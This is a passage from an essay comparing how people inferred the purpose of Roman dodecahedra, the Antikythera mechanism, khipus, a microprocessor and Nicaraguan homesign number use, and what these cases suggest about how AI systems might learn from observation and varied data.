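| Case | Examples available | Could they see people using it? | Could they experiment? | What they already knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman dodecahedra | More than 100 | No | Only with copies | Roman life and metalworking |
| Antikythera mechanism | One, badly damaged | No | Only with models | Greek, astronomy and engineering |
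| Khipus | Around a thousand | No, for the Inca period | No | Arithmetic and Spanish records |
| Microprocessor | One design, with almost unlimited recordings | No, only games starting up | Yes | How computers work, though the methods didn't use it |
| Numbers in Nicaragua | Years of daily life | Yes | Yes, by taking part | How to live and communicate with the people around them |

Archaeologists benefit from having the same kind of body as the people they study. They can pick up an axe and feel how to swing it. Locke also counted in tens, as the Incas did. That advantage probably wasn't essential, because a machine could detect that groups of knots rarely go above nine and that the totals work only in base ten. It is harder to see how a machine without human data would form the hypothesis that dodecahedra were ritual objects. Archaeologists suspect it because they know that people elsewhere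 have treasured objects with no practical use. A language model might suggest the same thing, but it would rely on what people have written about religion.

Archaeology is a pessimistic guide to what AI could learn because archaeologists have so few examples to work from. An AI system can train on video of people opening thousands of doors, but no archaeologist has seen anyone use a dodecahedron. However, the microprocessor study suggests that more data helps only if it adds something different. Jonas and Kording would have learned very little from another hour of the chip starting *Donkey Kong*, but they might have learned a lot from a program that only added numbers.

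A system in a modern city could also wait for somebody to use an unfamiliar object, or pick it up and see who objects. The homesigners had opportunities like these for years and still did not learn exact numbers above three. A machine may not have that difficulty, since ordinary software can count exactly without number words. But the system could still miss practices that people carry out mostly by talking, such as agreeing on a contract, unless it learned to understand the speech it recorded.
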